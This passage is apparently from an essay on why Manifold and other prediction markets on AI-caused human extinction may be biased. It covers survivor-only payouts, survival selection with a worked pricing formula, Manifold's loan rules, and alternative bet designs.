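King's 38% and Dillard's 14% are both Manifold prices about AI and the end of humanity. King's statement also covers fates worse than extinction, which should raise its price, but it stops in 2075, which should lower it. If both prices were direct estimates of the danger, they would imply at least a 24% chance that AI causes a fate worse than extinction before 2075. More likely, the prices differ because they come from different traders with different incentives, and because King's traders are guessing at a future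 verdict on 2023, which could be far from their own estimate of the danger today.

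## Why paying only survivors can bias the price

The Manifold market that puts a 14% chance on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 is an extinction market, a direct bet on whether everyone will die, so only NO shares can reward anyone. If traders cared only about their winnings and didn't mind the wait, they would value YES shares at nothing and NO shares at Ṁ1 whatever they believed, and the price would fall to zero.

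Some traders do think this way. A commenter on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* had seen people explain their bets against extinction by saying "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". In unusual cases, people who bet on extinction could still collect. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* counts only biological humans, so YES holders could be paid if everyone had moved into computers by then.

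A commenter on that market multiplied five Metaculus estimates: a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for the transition going badly, 75% for an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people if it killed 10%, and 40% for such a collapse ending in extinction. The product is 3.6%, for this decade alone. Metaculus's direct estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was lower, at 1.4%. We would expect this if forecasters shade their answers on questions that can be scored only if people survive. But the five questions fit together only loosely, as the commenter acknowledged.

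### Whether anyone could profit before the end

Financial markets have the same problem, with far more money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that interest rates are evidence about AI. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. People who expect to die soon or become enormously rich have little reason to save. If many people expected either, lenders would have less money to lend, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. In their model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 adds 13 percentage points to the 30-year rate. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Either investors had good reason to think such AI was far off, or they were missing a chance to make a fortune.

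Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody could claim the fortune. Traders correct a price early because they expect that everyone will later see the same thing and the price will move to match. A prediction market therefore needs a later public observation or a verdict from a named judge. Nobody can run a market on whether potassium causes weight loss, only on what an experiment will report or what a judge will say about the evidence in five years.

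Yudkowsky imagines a trader who learns from an infallible source that AI will have killed everyone by 2030. The trader can profit over the next two years only if enough other people come to the same view in time, which Yudkowsky thinks they won't. Even a week before the end, a bond trader who suspects the truth will take a holiday with the family instead of betting on it, because they could lose their job if they're wrong and won't live to collect a bonus if they're right. Calm prices therefore show that traders don't expect everyone to agree that doom is near, though the traders may still expect doom themselves.

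*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by working backwards. If a machine pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when everyone is either dead or too rich to care, it is worthless to whoever owns it on the last day. Nobody should then want to buy it the day before, or the day before that, so it is worthless today even to people who know exactly what is coming.

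Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that the market would have a chance to correct itself unless AI destroyed humanity overnight, and that anyone refusing to bet for this reason should be sure they believe the end would be that sudden. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought AI would more likely speed up economic growth first, or cause wars and terrorism, so that interest rates would rise while traders were still alive to benefit. A commenter on the other post pointed out that people who foresaw the progress of AI had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. The post's author agreed, and explained that the argument covered only the narrow case in which savings lose their value.

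These replies show that a pessimist can make money before extinction, but only from growth or other people's alarm. On an extinction market, someone could buy YES at 14% and sell at 30% after a frightening incident. Whoever holds the shares last still gets nothing, so the price would partly forecast how frightened later traders will be. We also can't assume the market is efficient, since Chow and colleagues themselves write that market efficiency "simply does not hold" on play-money sites like Manifold.

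### How survival selection lowers the price

King's market has the judge that Yudkowsky said a market needs, and it treats both sides alike, since neither is paid unless humanity survives. But the market is more likely to pay out if the risk was low, an effect called survival selection.

*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates the bias with a die. A contract pays $1 if the roll is 4, 5 or 6, and a roll of 1 cancels all bets. The chance of rolling 4, 5 or 6 is one half, but the bets stand on only five of the six rolls, and three of those five win, so the fair price is $0.60. In general, the fair price of a yes-or-no contract is the chance of the event given that the bets stand. A further 10% chance that something unrelated to the roll cancels all bets would not change the price.

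King's market pays a percentage, which takes one more step. Let *r* be the underlying risk, and suppose that the experts of 2100 can work it out and report it. Today's traders don't know *r*, but their average estimate of it is μ. Humanity survives with probability 1 − *r*. A trader who buys YES at price *c* gains *r* − *c* in that case. Otherwise the trader is dead, and the bet makes no difference. The price is fair if the average gain, counting each possible *r* in proportion to the chance of surviving it, is zero:

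E[(1 − *r*)(*r* − *c*)] = 0

Here E stands for the average over everything the trader thinks *r* might be. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = E[*r*(1 − *r*)] / (1 − μ) = μ − Var(*r*) / (1 − μ)

where Var(*r*), the variance, is the average squared distance between *r* and μ. The fair price is below the average risk whenever the trader is unsure of *r*.

Suppose a trader thinks the risk is equally likely to be 80% or 5%, which averages to 42.5%. Out of 100 futures with the 80% risk, humanity survives in 20, and a YES share pays Ṁ0.80 in each. Out of 100 with the 5% risk, it survives in 95, and a share pays Ṁ0.05. The average payout over the 115 futures with survivors is Ṁ0.18, so a trader who believes the risk is 42.5% should pay only Ṁ0.18 for a share.

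The discount depends heavily on how far apart the possibilities are:

| Equally likely levels of risk | Average risk | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5% for certain | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 35% or 50% | 42.5% | 41.5% |
| 25% or 60% | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| 5% or 80% | 42.5% | 18.0% |

People disagree about AI more than about most dangers, so the bottom rows are probably closer to the truth than the top ones. The calculation also works in reverse. If the risk is either 80% or 5%, a price of 38% is fair for someone who thinks the higher risk is about 79% likely. That person's average estimate of the risk is 64%.

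The gap disappears if the experts resist hindsight bias and instead report the probability that the evidence of 2023 supported. If that was 42.5%, they will say 42.5% in every future where there are experts, and a share is worth Ṁ0.425. A small gap returns if traders are unsure what the evidence supported. A trader who thinks it supported either 30% or 55%, and that it was a fair guide to the danger, should pay about Ṁ0.40.

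The formula leaves out some complications. Nuclear war or an asteroid could also prevent the poll, but as with the die, this doesn't change the fair price if such disasters are equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous. A fate worse than extinction might leave people able to run the poll, which would weaken the selection effect. An AI catastrophe between 2075 and 2100 would strengthen the effect if such catastrophes are more likely when AI is dangerous.

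The formula also leaves out a loss that traders bear even in a future without survivors: they can't use the mana they staked on other markets in the meantime. If a trader counts the stake as a full loss in that future, a YES share is worth *r*(1 − *r*), since it pays *r* with probability 1 − *r*. That product is at most 0.25, when *r* is 50%. At a price of 38%, such a trader would never buy YES, however dangerous they thought AI was, unless they expected the experts to give a higher figure than their own.

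By the same calculation, a NO share is worth (1 − *r*)². For someone who puts the risk at 5%, that is Ṁ0.90, well above the price of Ṁ0.62. Optimists therefore have a reason to trade while pessimists have a reason to stay away, so this market has some of the one-sidedness of extinction markets.

### Polls, surveys and free loans

The argument above applies to traders who want to win, but Manifold users may just be saying what they think. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* advertised a set of markets that included "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", on which nobody can collect winnings. A commenter replied that such markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls", which are interesting but need careful reading.

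In a separate discussion on LessWrong, one reader doubted the bias was large, because markets on AI risk gave about the same answers as expert surveys and most people on a play-money site probably bet in good faith. Another replied that, if so, the market is a strangely weighted poll without the incentives that are supposed to make markets better than polls.

Both points seem right, but agreement with surveys is weak evidence that the bias is small. Surveys and markets on this subject don't agree very closely. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Manifold's 14% for AI alone is higher than both, even though the incentive to buy NO should push it down. Manifold's users may be more worried about AI than the tournament's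 participants were, and nobody knows what probability they would give if they could be paid for being right.

In 2022, the creator of a Manifold market running to 2030 gave another reason to expect little distortion. Manifold gave traders interest-free loans of the mana they had staked, to be repaid when the market settled. Anyone who knew that the world would end before 2030 could bet on later markets and never repay the loans. The loans would also reduce distortion in King's market, since a pessimist who gets the whole stake back loses nothing by buying YES.

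Manifold's loan rules are less generous now. Manifold's *New financial system* (January 2026) introduced loans that cost 0.03% a day and left existing interest-free loans unchanged. Manifold's undated FAQ still lists a free daily loan for every user of 1% to 3% of the value of their positions, depending on their membership. But loans on any single market can't exceed 5% of a user's equity, which is the value of their positions minus what they owe. A trader with equity of Ṁ1,000 could borrow at most Ṁ50 against King's market. If the trader had spent Ṁ217 to move the price from 38% to 50%, as in the earlier illustration, at least Ṁ167 would stay tied up.

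A loan also arrives after the trader has paid for the bet. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the example of a fair Ṁ100 bet on a coin flip that settles in a week, made by someone who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The wait costs this trader Ṁ6.8 without loans and Ṁ6.6 with them. Loans help more in a long market, because at 1% of the remaining stake each day they would return 97% of the original stake within a year if there were no caps. Someone whose bet stays open until 2100 also has to guess what the loan rules will be. In a discussion on Manifold (2026), a user recalled that the daily rate had once been 4%, and had since dropped from 1.5% to 1%.

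Loans return only the stake. Even with a free loan, a pessimist who buys YES on an extinction market can never collect winnings, while an optimist who buys NO can.

### Other ways to bet on the danger

Some creators set their markets to be cancelled if everyone dies. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether Yudkowsky will then admit he was wrong, and it resolves N/A if every human dies within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated. This rule keeps one side from winning by default, though nobody would be alive to cancel the market. The price is a forecast only for futures in which people survive, which suits a question explicitly about those futures but would not suit one about how likely survival is.

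The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century* tried to correct for survival directly. In that market, a panel in 2100 answers with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, alpha and beta, and a mean of alpha/(alpha + beta). Seeing one survival adds 1 to alpha, so the creator subtracts 1 from the panel's alpha before settling. If the panel answers with an alpha of 3 and a beta of 2, a mean of 60%, the correction gives 2 and 2, a mean of 50%.

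The subtraction works if all the panel has learned since 2024 is that it survived. But suppose decades of research have shown the panel that the chance of survival was almost exactly 80%, and it answers with 800 and 200. Taking 1 from 800 changes the mean by only about 0.02 percentage points. Panels that would find a high chance of survival are still more likely to exist than panels that would find a low one, and traders will still price that in.

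Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. An optimist pays $100 today, and the pessimist repays $200 in 2050 if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, the pessimist profits on average if the chance of doom by then is above 50%, and can enjoy the money while alive. An ordinary loan works similarly. Chow and colleagues note that someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year expects to repay only half of a zero-interest loan.

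The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. A pessimist who sets aside $200 to guarantee repayment has nothing extra to spend, but without that guarantee the optimist may never see the money. One suggestion is to give the pessimist an extra year after the deadline to earn it. A critic of the borrowing idea doubted that anyone would make an unsecured loan for fifteen years or more, since most people who wanted one would default. The terms of these bets would therefore reflect the borrower's reliability as well as the chance of doom.

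Traders can also bet on AI disasters that leave most people alive. One Manifold user opened markets on disasters of several sizes, expecting the probability to fall in a regular curve as the death toll rises, as it does for plagues and wars. Suppose traders give 9% to an AI disaster that kills a million people and 3% to one that kills a hundred million. If another hundredfold increase in deaths also cuts the probability to a third, a disaster big enough to kill everyone has a probability of about 1%.

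Both sides can win these markets, but any estimate of extinction risk drawn from them is a guess. If a powerful AI would do little visible harm until it could kill everyone at once, the smaller disasters are almost no evidence about extinction. Creators also have to decide what counts as an AI disaster, and the same user had not decided whether to count a pandemic that started when a laboratory used AI to design a pathogen.

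A pessimist might prefer to bet on policies that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on building data centres. If it passes, the pessimist wins money and has longer to spend it. But this distorts the policy's price. Suppose a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and the chance of doom before the market settles is 50% overall but 10% if the moratorium passes. The fair price is then 20% × 0.9/0.5 = 36%, by the rule in *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*.

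Over short periods the distortion is tiny. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could slow AI by cutting off the supply of chips, and the same post estimates that the distortion would have raised the price of a 2025 market on an invasion from 9 cents to about 9.3. It also isn't always clear which side a pessimist should take. One critic argued that money for reducing the risk is worth most when a policy passes or fails narrowly, and much less when humanity is already safe or doomed. Another observed that a $100 bet on a moratorium also offers $100 to anyone who can block it.

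The 2022 tournament scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. This avoids both the wait and the need to survive, but it rewards knowing what the other participants think. Someone who found decisive evidence of danger would gain nothing from it unless the others were about to change their minds. Yudkowsky's bond trader is in the same position. Metaculus gives no prize for honesty on extinction questions and just encourages forecasters to enter what they believe.
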